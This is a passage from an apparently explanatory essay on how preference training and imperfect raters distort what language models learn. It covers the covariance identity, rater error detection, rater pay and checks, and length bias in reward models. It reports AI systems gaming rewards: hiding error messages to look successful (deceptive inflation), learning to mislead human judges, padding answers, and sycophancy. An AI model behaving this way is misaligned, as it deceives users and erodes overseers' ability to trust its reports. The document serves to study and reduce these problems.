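| Reward weight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Share of effort when λ = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
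| Distortion index when λ = 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Share of effort when λ = 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Distortion index when λ = 0.2 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.80 |

When the reward drives half of the system's behaviour, accuracy's share of effort falls from 0.60 to 0.30. This happens because the reward makes everything else more attractive, even though it doesn't penalise accuracy.

### Where the argument fails

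The theorem follows from its assumptions, but several of the conclusions that Wang and Huang draw from it don't.

According to their Corollary 1(a), a quality with a higher distortion index gets more effort. The λ = 0.2 rows are a counterexample, because accuracy has the lowest index but gets the most effort. The proof assumes that the true weights are equal, which the corollary's stated conditions don't require. With logarithmic returns, the index ranks qualities by their actual effort relative to their optimal effort, so it can still show which quality a reward distorts most, but not which quality gets the most effort.

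Part (b), which says that a measured quality gets too much effort exactly when its reward weight exceeds its true weight, doesn't hold in general because it depends on the units of the reward. Suppose the true weights are the same as before and λ = 0.5, but the reward weights are 2 for fluency, 0.3 for tone and 0 for accuracy. Tone's reward weight is above its true weight of 0.2, yet its share of effort falls from 0.20 to 0.15 because so much effort goes to fluency. With logarithmic returns, the claim holds if the reward weights and true weights have the same total. With other kinds of returns, equal totals may not be enough. This is also a practical problem, because a reward model's scores are in log-odds of a rater's choice, and nobody knows how to convert those into units of what the developer wants.

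A more basic trouble concerns what it means for an evaluation to be incomplete. Wang and Huang assume that the evaluation reports fewer numbers than there are qualities, and they argue that a single overall score is the worst case because it compresses everything into one number. But suppose that the single score is

0.2 × fluency + 0.2 × tone + 0.6 × accuracy

The reward weights and the effective weights then both equal the true weights, so there is no distortion for any λ. A single score is enough if it gives each quality its true weight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point when they compare giving a machine the true human objective to "selling the firm to the agent", economists' simplest cure for misaligned incentives. The zero weight on accuracy causes the damage in Proposition 1, so a developer can't fix it by adding ten more scores if none of them responds to accuracy.

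Wang and Huang also claim to prove that the problem grows without limit as AI systems get more tools, such as search engines and code interpreters. They assume that T tools bring at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities, one for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact, where α is the fraction of pairs that do. They also assume that the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T². If every pair interacts (α = 1), ten tools bring at least 55 qualities and a hundred bring at least 5,050. A developer who can check five qualities per tool would cover about 91% of them with ten tools and about 10% with a hundred.

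The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rates. Those rates hold only if the same fraction of tool pairs interacts however many tools there are, and if each quality takes separate effort to check. But a single test of whether the system booked the right flight might cover dozens of interactions. Many of the unchecked interactions may also matter little, and Proposition 1 doesn't show that distortion increases as the covered fraction falls. Wang and Huang suggest a good experiment, which is to give one base model more and more tools and see whether the qualities outside the evaluation get worse.

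Finally, the theorem compares the system's behaviour with the best possible behaviour, but a developer who fears crowding out needs to compare it with the behaviour before training. If training also doubled the budget B in the example with λ = 0.5, accuracy would get 30% of twice as much effort, the same amount it got under the true weights with the old budget. Wang and Huang accept that unmeasured qualities can "free-ride" on effort that goes into related measured ones, but reply that some under-investment will remain. That is true, but accuracy can be below its ideal level and still be higher than before training.

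### The covariance identity

In their analysis of sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues work out what happens to an unmeasured quality without assuming any budget of effort. They use the exact solution of the training objective, π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Let g(y) be the amount of some quality in answer y. For example, g could be 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one. Write E for an average over the new policy and E₀ for an average over the base policy. Averaging g under the new policy is the same as averaging it under the base policy with each answer reweighted:

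E[g] = E₀[g × exp(r/β)] / Z

The probabilities must add up to one, so Z = E₀[exp(r/β)]. Subtracting the old average gives

E[g] − E₀[g] = (E₀[g × exp(r/β)] − E₀[g] × E₀[exp(r/β)]) / Z

The expression in brackets is the definition of a covariance, so

change in g = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

A quality rises if it tends to go with high reward among the base policy's answers to a question, and falls if it tends to go with low reward. If it doesn't covary with reward, it stays the same.

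In the New Zealand example with β = 1, the wrong paragraph scores 0.85 points higher than the short answer. If the short answer's weight exp(r/β) is set to 1, the wrong paragraph's weight is about 2.33 and Z is 1.27. The covariance of accuracy with this weight is −0.213. Dividing by Z gives −0.168, the same fall in accuracy as before, from 80% to about 63%.

Suppose the reward depends only on warmth, with the same 0.85-point advantage for warm answers. The base policy gives warm answers 60% of the time, and five out of six of these are accurate, compared with half of its curt answers. Its overall accuracy is 70%, and training raises it to 76%. Suppose instead that the base policy gives warm answers 40% of the time, and that half of these and five out of six curt answers are accurate. Its overall accuracy is again 70%, but training with the same reward lowers it to 63%. Crowding out therefore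 requires a negative covariance between the reward and accuracy. A limited budget of effort can produce one, but so can many other things, such as a rater's ignorance of dates.

The identity also gives C₁₂ a meaning for language models. Suppose that two qualities follow a joint normal distribution under the base policy, each with variance 1, and that their correlation is c. If the reward is a₁ times the first quality, training raises the average of the first by a₁/β and changes the average of the second by c × a₁/β. Comparing these changes with the teacher's responses to a bonus gives

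C₁₂ = −βc / (1 − c²)

Tasks that compete, in that work on one makes the other more tiring, correspond to qualities that are negatively correlated in the base policy's answers. Tasks that help each other correspond to positively correlated qualities. If a unit of the first quality is worth B₁, a unit of the second is worth B₂, and their correlation is c, rewarding the first is worthwhile only if B₁ + cB₂ is positive. With c = −0.5 and the second quality worth twice as much as the first, the gain and the loss cancel. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gave a best bonus of zero in the same case. The theory therefore carries over rather well if correlation takes the place of fatigue, though real qualities won't follow a normal distribution precisely, and the correlation can be different for very high rewards.

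Economists have begun to model preference training this way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats RLHF as an exponential reweighting of answers. Its model implies that RLHF helps when the objective is stable and matches what people want, but makes a language model less flexible when different uses need different mixtures of qualities.

Using the identity requires computing the covariance among answers to the same question. Easy questions may get answers that are both warm and accurate while hard ones get answers that are neither, and pooling them would produce a positive correlation that is irrelevant to choosing between two answers to one question. The identity also doesn't cover answers that the base policy never gives, because a probability of zero stays at zero when multiplied by any reward.

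### When habits spread between questions

The exact solution treats every question separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a version of the identity that allows for shared parameters. At each training step, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. This holds for any training algorithm, as long as the definition of the trait stays fixed. George Price published the same equation in 1970 to describe how traits change under natural selection. It explains why traits can spread without being useful. For example, foxes that a Soviet geneticist bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears.

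Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint about the answer, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right. They then tested the models with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint, while those trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time ended up with almost no tendency to follow them. The step-by-step equation matched the measured changes to within 0.033.

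The reward in this experiment was perfectly accurate, yet the model still came to follow wrong hints. Shapira and colleagues' identity, applied to each test question alone, would predict the opposite, because following a wrong hint never earns a reward. The habit of following hints probably spread from questions with right hints, where it earned rewards and was easier to learn than arithmetic. So a developer can't rely only on the covariance within each question. The step-by-step equation includes such spillovers, but it needs the probabilities after each update, so it can explain past changes but can't forecast a whole training run.

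### Evidence that qualities improve together

If correlation decides the matter, unrewarded qualities should sometimes improve, and there is now quite a lot of evidence that they do.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 chat prompts, using a reward model that was given no reference answers. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. Training instead on maths problems with an automatic check of the final answer raised it to 79.8%. The gain from chat training came mostly from fewer reasoning errors rather than tidier formatting. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness. If so, the reward partly measured accuracy.

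Their results in the other direction are easier to interpret, because checking the final answer to a maths problem clearly doesn't measure conversation. Maths training raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, from 4.3% to 29.9%, while chat training raised it to 61.2%. Conversation therefore improved a lot without being rewarded, but less than half as much as when it was rewarded. The starting model had no training as an assistant, so both abilities had plenty of room to improve at once.

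With the same reward model throughout, replacing half of the maths prompts with chat prompts barely changed the MATH500 score, from 78.8% to 78.6%, and raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.3% to 54.0%. When the researchers used the automatic check for the maths half, the maths score rose to 81.0% but the win rate fell to 46.5%.

OpenAI has reported similar effects for honesty and safety. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. Compared with a model that got the same amount of ordinary training, this one did better on 44 of 53 evaluations. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In another run, the new conversations were all about health,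 and the model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

This is strong evidence that good behaviour can spread between subjects. It is weaker evidence about qualities as different as warmth and accuracy, because many of the evaluations tested honesty and caution, which are similar to the traits in the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared evaluation scores across a range of OpenAI's models and found an average correlation of only about 0.1 between two evaluations. Good qualities therefore tend to go together only slightly, which is a weak basis for assuming that any particular pair will.

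Surveys of the field also suggest that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Researchers have used "alignment tax" for the abilities a model loses when developers train it to be helpful and harmless, and OpenAI's InstructGPT got worse on several reading and reasoning tests in 2022. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes such losses to particular training recipes and calls them "not a fundamental constraint". According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reinforcement learning on maths preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on worked examples did, though improvements in reasoning don't carry over to every setting.

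Older evidence from small models is more mixed. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on a general dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. On average, the models got 31% better at recognising immoral actions, but their accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions fell by 25%, their agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, and they leaked 12% more private information. Toxicity hardly changed. Most of the decline in accuracy and the rise in stereotyping came from an initial stage in which the models imitated the answers raters had chosen, before any optimisation against a reward. The extra privacy leaks came mainly from the preference training.

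The improvement in ethics may also be misleading. Li and colleagues tested ethics by asking the models whether various immoral actions were against human morality, so "yes" was always the right answer. They tested stereotyping by asking whether the models agreed with biased statements, so "yes" was always the wrong answer. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would have done better on the first test and worse on the second.

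## Listing the qualities wanted and testing which ones raters notice

Whether preference training harms accuracy depends partly on which mistakes raters catch. A developer can test this before training a model. She lists the qualities she wants and gives each a rough weight. She then takes a set of good answers, adds a known fault to some, and leaves the rest unchanged. Raters judge the whole set under their normal time limits. Experts judge the same set with time and sources to check the answers, but without knowing where the faults are.

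The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Quality | Weight | Planted fault | Raters who catch it | Experts who catch it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct dates and figures | 0.4 | A changed year | 30% | 95% |
| Nothing important missing | 0.2 | A deleted warning | 20% | 80% |
| Relevance | 0.2 | A paragraph on a different topic | 85% | 95% |
| Clear prose | 0.1 | A garbled sentence | 95% | 95% |
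| Friendliness | 0.1 | A curt opening | 90% | 90% |

The weights can be rough. Multiplying each weight by the gap between experts and raters gives 0.26 for dates and figures, 0.12 for omissions and 0.02 or less for the rest. Dates and figures would still rank first if the developer halved or doubled any single weight.

Hosking and colleagues offer a reasonable starting list of ten faults, including factual errors, self-contradiction, repetition, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request. They left out qualities they considered too subjective, such as ease of understanding. Leaving these out makes the test easier to run, but people want answers they can understand, and a list limited to checkable faults will omit some of the same qualities that the reward omits.

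The untouched answers matter because raters also report errors that aren't there. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. They rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the question. Raters probably report some errors just because they dislike the answer.

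### How much detection is enough

Suppose raters compare a fluent answer that contains an error with a plain answer that is right. Those who notice the error choose the right answer, and the others choose the fluent one 80% of the time. If a share d of raters notice, the wrong answer wins this share of comparisons:

(1 − d) × 0.8

If raters detect the error 30% of the time, the wrong answer wins 56% of comparisons, so it gets the higher reward. If they detect it 50% of the time, the wrong answer wins only 40%. The break-even detection rate is 37.5%.

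In the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer scores 0.24 points higher than the correct one in the first case and 0.41 points lower in the second. If the base policy gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and β is 0.25, training raises that share to 40% in the first case and lowers it to 5% in the second. So a moderate improvement in detection can reverse the effect of training, even if half the raters still miss the error.

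More generally, if raters who miss the error choose the fluent answer with probability f, the break-even rate is 1 − 1/(2f). It rises to 47% when f is 95%, and it can't exceed 50% as long as everyone who notices the error votes against the fluent answer. But if one in five of those raters choose the fluent answer anyway, the break-even rate in the original example rises from 37.5% to 50%. The developer therefore has to record which answer raters choose as well as whether they notice the error.

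She should ask for the choice first. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. Having raters check for errors first would spoil a test of how they normally behave, but it might be a simple way to improve the ratings themselves. It would probably take about twice as long, judging by the study's pay of £0.60 per pair of answers for marking errors and £0.30 for an overall score.

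The test doesn't need to be very large. Estimating a detection rate near 37.5% to within five percentage points takes about 360 independent judgements for each kind of fault. Judgements of the same answer aren't independent, so the developer should spread them over many answers.

### What raters missed in earlier studies

Hosking and colleagues measured how much an assertive tone hides errors by giving models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for seven kinds of error. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid £0.60 per pair of answers and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so that worker spent less than three minutes on each pair on average.

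| Tone requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers caught at most about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in authoritative ones, assuming every error they reported was real. Only the rate for cautious answers is above the break-even rate in the example. The percentages are rough, since the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew what they were testing. By their count, the authoritative answers also contained errors more often than the cautious ones, which tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. A reward for sounding sure would then favour answers that are wrong more often and whose errors are harder to spot.

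Errors can also become harder to detect during training. Wen and colleagues had 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judge small models' answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judge their programs. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the judges' approval of its answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs it rose from 30% to 48%. The judges used the full three minutes on answers both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't getting lazier. The trained model wrote more convoluted code that still passed the few simple tests the judges tried.

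*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts serious doubt on what caused this. Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and found that it cut off the stories the questions were about. In about 86–88% of cases, the model being trained received too little of the story to work out the answer, and the reward models never received the stories. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with one of the two reward models, using full stories, a newer language model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about what guessing would achieve, to 72%.

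The original team's reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

Chandna and colleagues are right that a careful developer would avoid this set-up, so the experiment is poor evidence about how often ordinary preference training makes models misleading. But they did not repeat the human judging, and they don't dispute that the judges approved more wrong answers from these models. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it couldn't measure accuracy, and the policy trained on it learned to be persuasive without being right. A developer should therefore repeat the planted-error test with answers from the trained model, because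 raters may catch fewer mistakes in them than in the base policy's answers.

### When raters see only part of the work

Raters can't notice what they aren't shown, even with more time. Language models now often run commands, browse the web and edit files, while the rater may see only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what preference training does in this situation.

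In a simplified version of their main example, a model can try to install some software, and the attempt works half the time. A success is worth 3 to the user, a failure with a visible error message is worth −2, and not trying is worth 0. The model can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −4, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing.

The rater sees only the log. If it is empty, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the model hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, so she values an empty log at −1.

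| What the model does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.0 |

Training on this rater's scores favours hiding errors, even though that is the worst option. She reasons correctly from what she sees and allows for some hiding, but showing errors would score higher only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

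Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best to raters isn't really the best, raters overestimate it more than they would the truly best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Let G be the true value of what the model did and G_obs the value a rater expects from what she sees. For any policy, the average of G_obs minus the average of G equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the average of G_obs and lowers the average of G, so the gap between overestimate and underestimate must grow.

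The first case, such as hiding errors, is called deceptive inflation. The second becomes a problem, called overjustification, when the model gives up real value to reassure the rater. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater assumes that silence means the model did nothing. Training then favours long, detailed logs, even if the rater would rather not read them. Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

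A developer who knew what raters believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of their examples. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four, while training that accounted for the raters' beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy. The ratings were also insufficient in the fourth version, and the model went on hiding errors.

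Specifying a rater's beliefs about everything a model might have done is impractical. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling only which features the rater thinks are present. One of its examples concerns a security flaw in code. Suppose a rater scores working code 1 and similar code with a flaw she notices −4, so the flaw lowers the score by 5 points. If the developer knows she missed a flaw in another piece of code she scored 1, its corrected score is −4. But if she never notices a flaw in any of the code, her scores are compatible with any value for flaws, including a positive one.

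The correction requires knowing what the rater missed. A planted-fault test shows this for the faults the developer planted. For everything else, Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to help estimate raters' beliefs, but they haven't tried it.

### Paying and checking raters

Raters respond to incentives too. Paying them per item rewards speed but not careful checking. At Hosking and colleagues' rate of £0.60 per pair, a rater who spent ten minutes looking up the facts for each pair would have earned £3.60 an hour. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and here the worker is a person with limited time and energy.

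One remedy is to pay raters more for correct decisions, which gives them a reason to try, but they can't check a passage of several thousand words in three minutes. Wen and colleagues paid their judges $3 for each correct decision about an answer and $1.50 for each incorrect one. The judges were wrong more than 40% of the time, even before the models' preference training.

For most comparisons, the developer doesn't know the right decision. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company can check its raters when people legitimately prefer different answers. In the paper's model, a rater judges some pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The usual check compares her choices with an expert's, but this works badly when careful people disagree.

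If 70% of careful raters prefer the first answer in a pair, two of them agree only 58% of the time. Raters who choose at random agree 50% of the time, so it takes about 160 checks to tell a careful rater from a careless one with reasonable confidence. Liu and colleagues propose checking instead whether a rater makes the same choice when she sees a pair again. If a careful rater does so 90% of the time, about seven repeated pairs are enough.

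They also ask how to base pay on such checks. A company that can't observe quality directly does worse than one that can. If it pays in proportion to measured quality, the gap shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and no other contract shrinks it at a faster rate. If it pays a single bonus for passing a threshold, the gap shrinks more slowly, as 1/√(n log n).

Paying raters for consistency is risky, however, because it could encourage quick rules of thumb at the expense of accuracy. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or has a chatbot choose for her, can be perfectly consistent without checking anything. Planted errors are a better basis for a bonus because they have a known right answer, though the developer should keep changing the kinds of error so that raters don't learn to look only for certain ones. Consistency checks work well alongside planted errors, which can't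 show whether a rater is careful about matters of taste.

### What improves detection, and at what cost

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared ways to help raters. They had crowdworkers judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. They also built an AI rater that searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. It judged each sentence 50 times, and they measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that agreed.

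The rater time in this table is a rough estimate from the number of ratings per hour:

| Method | Accuracy | Rater time per sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One crowdworker | 75.1% | 2.4 minutes |
| Majority of about five crowdworkers | 80.6% | 13 minutes |
| One crowdworker with more practice | 82.7% | 4.6 minutes |
| AI rater | 87.7% | None |
| AI rater, with a crowdworker majority for the 15% of sentences where it was least confident | 89.3% | About 3 minutes |
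| The same, with crowdworkers also seeing the AI rater's evidence | 91.3% | About 3 minutes |

These figures count false alarms as well as missed errors, so they aren't detection rates. Still, the methods differ greatly in how much they improve results for the human time they take. Asking five people about every sentence takes much more time than having one person rate everything, and adds less than six points. Asking several people only about the doubtful sentences takes little more time than using one rater, and adds 14 to 16 points. The gain from practice is harder to interpret, because the practised raters also worked at about half the speed.

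Raters' accuracy depends on which parts of the AI's work they see. On the doubtful sentences, crowdworkers were right more often than the AI rater. Showing them its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made crowdworkers significantly worse when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that raters given a persuasive explanation may simply defer to it. Showing crowdworkers two AI arguments for opposite verdicts didn't help either, possibly because the crowdworkers ignored them.

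This is a reason for caution about AI critiques, in which a model points out possible flaws to a rater. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model that did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. If the AI is more accurate than the rater, a critique may mostly lead the rater to repeat the AI's judgments more slowly.

AI raters also catch some kinds of error better than others. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026), a study by researchers at the Japanese media company Nikkei, examined newspaper corrections and tested models on text with similar mistakes planted in it, such as wrong units and wrongly converted Japanese characters. GPT-5.4 scored only 52% at marking which words were wrong, measured by F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Marking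 exact words is harder than choosing the better of two answers, and newer models may do better. But published corrections are a good source of faults to plant, because they record mistakes that got past professional editors.

Most developers can't get enough experts to rate every comparison. It is usually better to have experts check a few hundred answers, which shows which faults the cheaper raters miss and whether a change in method has helped. Developers also need to repeat the check as raters gain experience. When Jain and colleagues tested their more experienced crowdworkers, showing them evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

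## Measuring what the reward pays for: length

Planting errors in answers tests the raters, but the reward model needs its own test because it may have learned to reward something nobody intended. Length is the best-studied case. Longer answers often contain more content, so raters choose them somewhat more often, and a reward model trained on those choices can learn to give higher scores for length itself. This is hard to distinguish from reasonably rewarding the extra content.

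### Rewriting the same answer

The most direct test is to have a language model rewrite an answer at two or three times the length, keeping its meaning, and then compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. Comparing the long and short answers already in a dataset is less reliable, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. If the long answers also have fewer typos, a reward model that responds only to spelling will seem to favour length.

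Rewriting an answer to change its length can cause the same problem, because the rewrite may change other things too. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. They therefore rewrite each answer twice, first making it longer and then shortening the long version, and compare the two rewrites. Suppose the original scores 2.0, the long rewrite 2.6 and the short rewrite 2.5. Comparing the long rewrite with the original would value the extra length at 0.6 points, but 0.5 of that came from tidying up, so the length itself is worth only 0.1.

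This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add the same amount to any answer's score. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a model told to write more will usually add examples and explanations, and a model told to write less will cut them.

Repeating text makes it longer without adding information, which helps separate the effect of length from that of content. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. They lengthened steps by duplicating them or by having a model reword them, and the longer steps consistently scored higher. The higher scores for duplicated steps are very clear evidence of length bias. But a reward model could pass this test and still score subtler padding too highly.

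The developer also needs to know which version people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that preference models chose the more verbose of two rewrites 60.1% of the time. That wouldn't be a fault if people made the same choices, so the researchers collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across all five, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons.

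### Comparing answers to the same question

A second test needs no rewriting. The developer draws many answers to each question from the base policy, scores them, and fits

reward = a + b × length

with a separate a for each question, so that differences between questions don't affect b, the number of reward points that go with each extra word.

This can't show that length causes the higher score, because the longer answers may be better. But we don't need to know the cause to predict how training will change length. The covariance identity implies that average length rises whenever longer answers tend to get higher rewards. If length and reward are roughly normal among the answers to a question, training raises average length by their covariance divided by β. Suppose length has a standard deviation of 100 words, reward has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is only 0.1. Training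 then adds about 20 words with β = 0.5 and about 100 words with β = 0.1.

### Training on length alone

Researchers had long noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from RLHF was due to longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of task and had AI judges compare the trained models' answers with the base policy's. Lengths are in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word.

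| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Correlation of reward with length, within a question | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
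| Win rate of the longest of eight base answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the third row by sorting answers into 20-token bands and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. The 2% is imprecise because few answers to general questions had the same length before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which left more overlap in length, the share was 15%. This method can also overstate the effect of length. If a model learns to add a useful warning, its answer moves into a longer band, and the method attributes the improvement to length.

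The length-only training replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer hits a target length L. The judges liked the results about as much as those of ordinary training, so as far as they could tell, the policy had learned little from the reward models that it couldn't have learned from the length formula.

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have been biased towards length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On general questions and conversation, the longest of eight answers from the base model was longer on average than the answers from length-only training, yet it won less often. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length. If so, rewarding only length also improved the content.

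Much of the extra text also seems to have been unnecessary. On general questions, ordinary training added 130 tokens and length-only training added 18, but their win rates were almost the same.

The raters were only partly responsible for the bias. In the general-question data, they chose the longer answer just 55.7% of the time. But the reward models' predictions were uncertain for most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

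### Taking length out of the evaluation

If the judges favour length too, a developer can't trust their verdict on whether training helped. The AI judge in AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's, strongly favoured length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

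Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. They then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. For the same model, the range of win rates shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The largest falls in rank were among open models that had been through RLHF.

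The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the correction removed more error than signal. However, the improvement fell just short of statistical significance, and Dubois and colleagues note that the site's voters may also reward surface features.

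The corrected score estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A model that writes longer answers because it includes more content may therefore lose credit for some of that content, and one that says the same thing in half the words gets no credit for saving the reader time.

### What newer reward models do

Developers have since tried to train this bias out, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school maths problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct one. The wrong answers averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. A model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

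| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, and its 83.7% came from favouring the longer one. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. A padded correct answer is still better than a wrong one, even if it is reasonable to mark down padding and the expanded answers may have been clumsy because a fairly small model wrote them. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong answer 44% of the time.

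Training with these newer reward models can still make answers longer. Skywork-Llama-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length on a broad set of prompts, and when Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used it to train a chatbot in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the answers doubled in length. This is probably because longer answers to chat questions contain more of what the reward model scores highly, even though it gives lower scores to padded maths answers. A developer who had run only the rewriting test, and only on maths, would have predicted shorter answers. Developers should run both tests on the kinds of prompts they will train on.

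Fein and colleagues also measured correlations within questions. The average size across their five models was 0.10, far below the 2023 figures, although the prompts and answers were different. As the calculation above shows, a correlation of 0.10 can still lengthen answers considerably if the developer optimises hard.

Other biases persist. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered its win rate against wrong answers by an average of 23 percentage points. The order of the options in multiple-choice questions affected the accuracy of all five models. All five also slightly favoured or disfavoured the writing style of particular language models, and sometimes preferred answers that agreed with a user's mistake.

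Fein and colleagues reduced several of these biases without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates, for example, verbose answers from concise ones, and removed it. This raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5%. The method also worked for hedging and partly for the order of options, but not for writing style or agreement with the user.

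### The same gain at half the length

Li, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with a common algorithm, GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, here eight, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The training raised the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts, from 77.2 to 90.6. It also raised the average length of the model's answers on the test from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

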